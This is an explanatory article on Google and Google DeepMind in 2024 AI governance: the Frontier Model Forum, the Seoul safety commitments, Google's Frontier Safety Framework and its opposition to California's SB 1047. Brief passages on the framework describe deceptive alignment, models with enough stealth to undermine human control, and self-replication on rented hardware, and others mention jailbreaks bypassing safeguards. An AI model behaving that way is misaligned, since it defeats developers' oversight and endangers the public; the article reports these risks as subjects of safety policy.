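# Google and Google DeepMind in the AI governance of 2024: the Seoul commitments, the AI safety institutes and California's SB 1047

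## Google's first safety promises and the Frontier Model Forum

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its own research group, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, runs it. The laboratory builds the Gemini models, which Google sells to other businesses and uses in its own products. In 2024 Google signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul, dealt with new government bodies that test AI models, and opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made some safety duties law. Google had already made safety promises at the White House in 2023 and co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, the same year.

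All of this concerned frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. A model stops counting as frontier AI as better ones appear. Governments singled out frontier AI because a dangerous new ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, will probably show up first in the most capable models.

Few governments could check for such abilities themselves in 2023, since most of the experts and nearly all of the models were inside companies. Britain, and soon afterwards the United States, responded by setting up AI safety institutes, which are technical offices inside government. Their staff test advanced models, develop better tests, and share what they learn with officials and developers. The institutes are not regulators. Neither could forbid a release, and each needed the developer's consent to examine a model before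 it was released to the public.

At the start of 2024, no American statute required Google to safety-test a frontier model before release, but the company had made voluntary promises. AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* reported that President Biden met seven AI companies, including Google, in July 2023 to seek voluntary safeguards. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new systems before release, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They also promised to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and to publish accounts of what their models could and could not do. The promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful than those already on the market, which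 excluded PaLM 2, Google's best released model that summer. The commitments did not assign an outside body to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking them.

### Who founded, governs and pays for the Forum

Within a week, on 26 July 2023, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed four aims: safety research, best practices, the exchange of knowledge with governments and others, and support for useful applications such as early cancer detection. In it, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke of sharing technical expertise with the other firms.

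The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* no longer includes the fourth aim and lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of safety, and to help companies, governments, universities and civil society share information. The Forum's work centres on severe risks to the public, chiefly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

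The definition of a frontier model changed as well. The founders first defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, read strictly, excludes every existing model. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, all models in wide use for at least twelve months. A company can therefore qualify without having the best current model.

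The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, and its income comes from members' fees. Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, became its first executive director in October 2023 (the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). A board of company representatives oversees the work, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six members, one for each firm. Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, holds Google's seat, and three of the other five members also work in policy or global affairs. In July 2023, and again that October, the founders promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives, but the annual report does not mention one.

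Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, when the Forum said that both had a record of building safety measures into their development work. To join, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publish guidelines for assessing their risks, and have safety reviews that can lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support. The page lists no penalty for a member that later fails to meet these conditions.

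### What the Forum did in 2024

In 2024 much of the Frontier Model Forum's work was to bring together safety staff from rival firms and write down what they could agree on. By August the Forum had set up three groups on particular dangers. The biology group was a standing panel of the firms' biosafety experts, who also held workshops with researchers from universities, industry and government. The second group brought together people who model cyber threats and test for them. The third worked on keeping the models themselves secure. Two further groups worked on safety evaluations and on safety frameworks, the written policies on severe risk that every member had promised in Seoul to publish.

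The Frontier Model Forum's output was mostly short papers. Its *Publications* lists seven issue briefs for 2024. The first, in May, covered measuring training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Two in July covered basic security practices and evaluations, and two in the autumn covered the components of a safety framework and AI for cyber defence. The last two, in December, were classifications of safety tests, including one for biology that sorts tests by method and by subject.

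One question in the work on evaluations was whether testers should measure absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is what a person could do with the model's help, while marginal risk is only what the model adds to what that person could already do with a search engine and a library. A model that recites a dangerous but widely available recipe looks bad when testers measure absolute risk but harmless when they measure marginal risk, so a company's choice of measure can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. The brief was meant to document emerging practice on such questions and was not binding.

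In February 2024 the Forum also joined a consortium that the US safety institute had convened. The consortium's task was to develop methods and standards for measuring the safety of AI systems, according to the Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. In September and December the Forum filed comments on federal documents about the misuse of models and about chemical and biological AI.

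### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum has pursued its second mandate, research, mostly by funding it. In October 2023 its four founders and four philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The Forum called the Fund an important part of keeping the White House promise to help outsiders find vulnerabilities. The grants serve that promise only indirectly, because a researcher who finds a flaw still needs a company that will accept the report and act on it.

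An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the Fund at first. In 2024 it made the first grants, to researchers it had invited to apply, for new ways of testing frontier models' capabilities and risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the funding to research on deployed versions of models. Grantees could therefore study Gemini after Google released it, but the Fund gave them no earlier access.

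That round paid $4 million to 12 recipients. The Fund has supported the Virology Capabilities Test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The test has 322 questions, many with laboratory photographs, and measures whether a model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong. This ability is a better sign of danger than textbook knowledge, because a novice is likely to get stuck on practical problems in the laboratory. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model helps with bacterial weapons.

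In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the Fund. That November the Forum awarded a second round of more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, but Meserole gives the total as more than $10 million in his letter in the annual report, which has no breakdown to explain the difference. The change of management matters more than this difference, because Meridian had separated the donors from the researchers who test their products, and now the companies' own association awards the grants. The topics of the second round (biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content) show no sign of favouritism.

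Google's part in this work is hard to isolate. It co-founded the Forum, pays fees, gave to the Fund and has a seat on the board. The size of its donation is unknown because the announcement gives only a combined total for all eight donors. The Forum issues its briefs in its own name, so it is unclear which ideas came from Google DeepMind or whether the laboratory changed its practices as a result. Google shares credit for the Forum's work in 2024 with the other members, of which there were three at first and later five.

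### Sharing information among rivals

The third mandate took longest. Competitors are wary of showing one another their weaknesses, and antitrust law gives them another reason for caution. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into models or tamper with them. Capabilities of concern include the ability to help with a nuclear or biological weapon or to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

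The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, explains the terms on which companies share information. A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or tests. Six firms were taking part, and the brief names Google DeepMind, rather than Google, as one of them. The Forum wanted to bring in other frontier companies and was exploring exchanges with governments.

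Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not give the number of exchanges or an example of a flaw that one firm had fixed because another had warned it. Confidentiality partly explains these omissions, but it also means the public has to rely on the members' own account.

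Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one against the owner's terms of service. There is a safety argument for stopping this, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the Forum, a safety body, was also serving the companies' commercial interests.

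A newer product can be traced to Google more directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common method for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, and how easily it could be used by an attacker or discovered. Larter said Google DeepMind had contributed to this first version, which is open to public comment until 21 December 2026. The scale will be of little use unless different assessors reach similar ratings, which the Forum is still testing.

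The Forum runs on a small budget. Its annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, or about half a million dollars per member in 2025. In each year, programmes accounted for 55 to 61 percent of spending and administration for 35 to 42 percent.

### Can the companies' own body hold them to account?

Critics doubted from the outset that companies could police themselves through the Frontier Model Forum. Fortune (2023) discussed the danger of lax rules that the industry had in effect helped to write. Fagan, the commentator it quoted, did not blame the companies for trying, but thought it was up to policymakers to guard against undue influence from anyone.

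The Forum wrote in August 2024 that its goal is "to inform and educate, not to lobby", and it states on its website that it does no lobbying. American law allows a 501(c)(6) organisation to lobby, so the Forum has chosen this restriction itself. Its members can still lobby on their own and through trade associations, as Google did over the California bill.

Informing policymakers can also be a way of persuading them, though. The Forum files comments with federal agencies, and in June 2026 it testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. US law does not class either as lobbying, but both reach the people who write the rules. The brief of May 2026 warns that overly broad duties to report incidents could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. That may well be right, and aviation offers some support for it, but it is also what a company facing such duties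 would want lawmakers to hear. The promise not to lobby addresses the complaint about influence but not the one about accountability, where the critics have the stronger case. The members choose the board and fund the Forum, which has no published means of disciplining any of them. It would be unfair to call this a broken promise, because the founders never presented the Forum as a regulator, but it would be a mistake to treat the Forum as a substitute for one.

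Three of the Forum's four founders now seem to want something stronger. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. By September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had just accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

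Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its template is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but FINRA can fine or expel its members and is supervised by a federal agency. The companies had also wanted federal oversight until a draft executive order stalled, and nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

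*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the order stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Meta, a member of the Forum, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The new authority would also specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, a job the Forum has never had. One person who had taken part in the Forum's work was still doubtful, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

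## What Google signed in Seoul and how it carried it out

The most detailed of those voluntary promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the large American developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Google's entry reads "Google / Google DeepMind", so the commitments apply to both the company and its laboratory.

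Tom Lue, general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind, said the commitments would "help establish important best practices on frontier AI safety among leading developers". Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to accompany it.

Google also signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which came out a day after the commitments and is easy to confuse with them. The pledge had 14 initial signatories, including Adobe, Salesforce and several Korean groups. Much of it concerns innovation and access, such as help for small firms, internships and services for vulnerable people. Its signatories promise to evaluate risks and respond to incidents, but they set no thresholds and do not promise to hold any model back.

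### The eight commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has three intended outcomes. Companies should manage the risks of their frontier models (commitments I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and let outsiders see enough of the work (VII and VIII). In shortened form, each company promised to:

- (I) assess risks over a model's whole life, always before deployment and sometimes before and during training;
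- (II) set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them;
- (III) explain how it will find and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights;
- (IV) set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model;
- (V) keep investing in its ability to do all this;
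- (VI) assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work;
- (VII) be publicly transparent about how it carries out the commitments, with some exceptions;
- (VIII) explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework, if they do.

By the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025, each company also had to publish a safety framework showing how it had met the commitments.

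Under commitment II, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. It must explain how it chose them and give examples of intolerable situations. It may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people use the model, as long as someone can tell whether the model has crossed it. Governments hoped to limit this freedom. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the European Union agreed on 22 May to develop shared thresholds with companies and researchers.

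Under Commitment IV, the strictest, a company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The commitment makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, or for a model whose benefits seem to outweigh its dangers. But the company still sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its mitigations are good enough, so it could technically keep the promise by setting the thresholds high.

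Commitment VII lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes this judgement itself. It should still give trusted actors, such as its home government, the details it cannot publish, but only "as appropriate".

That phrase occurs four times in the eight commitments, where it qualifies the duty to assess risks before and during training, the use of results from outside evaluations, the role of governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details. A company that skips one of these steps can say it was not appropriate. The text also includes no enforcer or penalty.

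Google also did not promise any particular institute early access to its models. The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) is therefore covered only as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government deems appropriate, and even then Google need only consider its results where it thinks fit. Releasing a model that the British institute has not tested would not in itself break the commitments. Failing to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limits is more serious, because the signatories separately affirmed that they would do this. British lawmakers relied on that promise when they accused Google of a breach over Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported.

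### Google's first framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described it as exploratory, thought the risks it covered were beyond the reach of existing models, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The document shows where Google stood when it signed the Seoul text, though it would be harsh to read it as the company's final answer.

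For risk assessment (I), Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations", tests designed to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. It aimed to repeat them each time a model's effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more raw computation. The warning had to come early enough that no model could become dangerous before the next round of tests. The schedule was fairly exact, but it was only an aim, and Google did not promise the test before every release that commitment I requires.

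Google's thresholds (II) were its "Critical Capability Levels", each meaning the least a model must be able to do to cause severe harm along a particular path. There were seven, in four domains:

- In autonomy, a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware.
- In biosecurity, a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or help an expert develop a new one.
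- In cybersecurity, a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, or enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack.
- In machine learning research, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or one that could automate the research entirely.

Google gave its reasons for each level, as it had committed to do. But apart from the tripling, the levels are defined with words such as "significantly" and "severe", so people could disagree about whether a model has crossed one. Google also did not describe any government input into its choice of levels.

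On mitigations (III), Google described two sets of levels, one for security and one for deployment. The security levels ran from 0, ordinary industry practice, to 4, where people generally have no access to the model weights and even a well-funded attacker would struggle to steal them. The deployment levels ran from ordinary safety training and filters to measures that would give high confidence that nobody could reach the dangerous capability, which Google called an open research problem. Google had not yet matched the levels to specific dangers, so a reader could not learn how well it would guard a model that was able to help with a biological weapon.

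If a model set off the alarm before mitigations were ready, Google wrote, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests (IV). Both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without suitable security or was deployed without suitable safeguards. This is close to the Seoul promise, but Google could add protocols instead of stopping. Dragan and colleagues also wanted mitigation plans to weigh overall benefits against risks, which commitment IV does not provide for.

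Google did best on investment (V): it had a dedicated Frontier Safety Team and had already tried its dangerous-capability tests on its own models. It did worst on accountability (VI) because it named no person or committee to decide whether a model could go ahead. On transparency (VII), it published the framework but did not commit to publishing test results, and it was still "exploring" when to alert outside bodies. It also planned to explore how independent third parties might take part (VIII).

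The day after publication, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. That seems fair if the framework is judged as a set of promises, because so much of it consisted of aims. It was better as a technical plan, and its testing schedule in particular was more specific than what Google has now.

### Later versions and the Paris deadline

Google DeepMind (2025) issued version 2.0 on 4 February, less than a week before the Paris summit opened, so Google met the deadline however it is interpreted. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, counted 20 signatories after four more companies joined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six of them, including Mistral and Zhipu, had still not published a framework.

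Version 2.0 extended the biological domain to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model behaves as its developers want while they are watching but secretly pursues other goals. Autonomy was no longer a separate domain, as the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows. Version 3.0, released on 22 September 2025, added harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened its definitions of the critical levels and would now decide explicitly whether a risk was acceptable.

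Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April, was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (Rijo, 2026). It has five critical levels instead of the original seven. Below them are two new "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, one for weapons and one for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control.

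Version 3.1 is in some respects much closer to the Seoul text than the first version was. Google now undertakes to assess a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. It has also matched its thresholds to security levels, which now come from a scale by RAND, an American research institute. Models that reach the critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation should have "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A model that has substantially sped up AI development should have level 3, and one that can replace any of Google's own teams of AI researchers at similar cost should have level 4. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining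 risk is acceptable.

Other parts are looser, and the sixfold and three-month testing intervals are gone. After the first assessment, Google fully tests a later version of a model only if it judges that the version has gained enough capability to change the earlier conclusion. This may be sensible, because fixed intervals can waste effort on trivial updates, but outsiders cannot check this judgement as they could have checked the old schedule.

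Google also removed the statement that it would put development or deployment on hold, and replaced it with conditions under which it will regard a risk as acceptable. When it assesses the risk of misuse, Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. It may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if other companies apply that level to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights are greater than the risks.

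Google has a reasonable argument for this. Strict security at one company does little for the public if a rival leaves an equally dangerous model unguarded, and the framework describes its recommendations as effective only if the whole field adopts them. But this marginal view of risk fits badly with commitment IV, which relies on thresholds that a company sets in advance. Google could reply that the Seoul text lets it build "other relevant risk factors" into a threshold, and that rivals' models are such a factor. The threshold would then change whenever a competitor released something dangerous, and if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

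Accountability remains weak. The governance section is one paragraph long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming the body that decides. Elsewhere, the decision is left to "the appropriate governance function". Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported in August 2026 that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, and that critics feared for the team's access and independence. The move does not breach Commitment VI, which lets companies organise themselves as they like, but it makes it more important for Google to state clearly and publicly who can stop a release.

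Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This aim does not cover models whose risks Google believes it has mitigated.

On 30 September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and restricted who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Version 3.1 includes limited release as an option, and Google reasons there that small private deployments may carry much less risk than public ones. Limited release is a milder step than the one in commitment IV, which is not to deploy the model at all.

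### How outsiders have rated the framework

Google's assessment depends a good deal on whether the assessor looks at which promises it made or at how firm they are. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting deployment and development. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy has all nine. Among the other companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have policies that do. But METR was describing the policies, and it counted a hedged promise the same as a firm one.

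Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed how much the same twelve companies had promised. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided into four equally weighted groups. They gave lower marks for phrases like "may consider". Google DeepMind came fifth with an overall score of 20 percent. Anthropic led with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

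| What SaferAI scored | Google DeepMind | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 27% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 12% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 34% |

Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk domains the researchers had suggested, and it did well on defining and justifying security levels, scoring 75 percent. It scored 10 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because it had not defined "heightened risk of severe harm". It was also one of eight companies that scored 25 percent or less on having a clear policy to stop development when safeguards fall short. METR had simply marked that policy as present.

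These percentages don't measure how far Google kept its Seoul promises. The benchmark is deliberately stricter than the commitments, and the researchers assessed only the written frameworks, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly. They also finished their assessment before version 3.1, in which Google described its governance and set conditions for accepting misalignment risk. The new governance paragraph probably wouldn't have raised Google's lowest score by much.

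Soon after the Paris summit, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies against the Seoul commitments. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and that every company's risk thresholds were vague. But the group credited Google, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, for addressing the dangers that safety experts worry about most.

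The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they write. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. Google DeepMind received a C overall and a C for its safety framework, and came third on both, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute could not tell which body inside Google can halt a deployment independently of the top executives. It also found that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had weakened or abandoned its pledge to pause unilaterally. The change in wording between versions 1.0 and 3.1 of Google's framework supports this finding.

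### Which promises now have legal force

The EU's AI Act has since made some of what Google promised in Seoul a legal duty for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which Google did in 2025. Kent Walker announced the decision on 30 July and warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

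The code's signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, so publishing a document of the company's own design is no longer enough. The code goes furthest beyond the Seoul commitments on thresholds. For each systemic risk, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. In Seoul, companies accepted only that it "should be possible" to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Google's current level for cyberattacks depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which will be hard to measure unless Google gives the AI Office a more exact definition than it has published.

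California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But developers still write their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as violating one. A violation is much harder to establish when the framework says the company "may" do something rather than that it "will".

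## Google's opposition to California's SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to adopting SB 1047, a much stricter law than SB 53, which it enacted a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. The legislature passed it in August over the objections of Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

### What the bill required

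The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put duties on the developers of "covered models". Until 2027 these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), using computing worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing needed to qualify, which meant the bill would apply to future models from Google and its rivals.

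The bill required developers to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, and other harms of similar gravity. The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so at least for information, the bill covered only the risk that the model added.

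SB 1047 would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model. They had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Developers also had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and publish a redacted version of the protocol. The state's Attorney General could ask for the full version.

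Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or the failure of an important control, to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

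The bill protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking these rules. It also protected those who reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same protection. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, a duty that would have applied to Google as a seller of cloud computing.

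A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million excluding labour, including $120 million for computing, would have passed both thresholds. Under the June text, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the development cost excluding labour, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later one. The final text applied the same percentages to the computing cost alone, lowering the maximums to $12 million and $36 million. It also limited this penalty to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the company to comply. Google could easily have afforded a $12 million penalty, but it had greater exposure to damages, which the bill did not cap.

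### Google's case and the trade groups' campaign

In a letter to lawmakers, Google claimed that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The claim about development is doubtful, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California and Google could not have escaped it by training its models in another state. The claim about deployment is more plausible. OpenAI's own letter quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, that companies might not release models in California. Wiener answered such predictions by recalling that opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had said everyone would leave California if it passed, and that this did not happen.

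*AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025), a survey based on the AI Lab Watch website, lists Google's registered position on SB 1047 as "Oppose Unless Amended", which suggests Google might have accepted a revised bill. But in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024), a journalist sympathetic to the bill, put Google beside Meta among the companies that opposed it unusually strongly. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* names Google among the firms that lobbied against SB 1047 and a separate bill on discriminatory AI.

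In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, and a committee then expanded the whistleblower protections in SB 1047. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about these provisions in their long letters, and Google declined to comment on them.

Trade groups ran much of the public campaign against the bill. Google was not on the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents in June, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript of the 2 July hearing, shows no speaker for the company. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both represent Google, opposed the bill on each occasion. Their arguments cannot be assumed to be Google's own, since Anthropic also belonged to TechNet and took a much friendlier view of the bill.

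### The main objections

Many opponents wanted Congress to act instead of California. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups, called for a national approach and pointed to the voluntary commitments many of its members had made at the White House. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were matters of national security for the federal government. TechNet thought federal agencies were already handling AI safety appropriately. Wiener said he would prefer a strong federal law, but Ghaffary (2024) reported that he believed California had a responsibility to lead while Congress did nothing. He also warned that the Republican Party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, the source of the federal standards TechNet wanted to wait for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That weakens the argument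 for waiting, though a single national standard would still be simpler for companies than fifty different ones.

At the July hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to making developers liable for other people's misuse. She compared the bill to a law that required engine designers to certify that nobody could build a dangerous car with their engine, and then held them liable for the car. Wiener replied that society does expect engine makers to design for safety. He added that people could already sue AI developers under ordinary liability law, and that only the Attorney General could enforce the new duties. The bill did not require anyone to guarantee that no harm would happen. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* also noted that the text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not mean full certainty. Bennett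 had a better point about criminal liability, since the June text required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

The dispute over open models, which anyone can download and alter, mattered more to Meta than to Google, whose Gemini models are closed. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that within a year everyone would be using open models from abroad, probably from China. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's control. If another company fine-tuned a model beyond the threshold, responsibility passed to that company.

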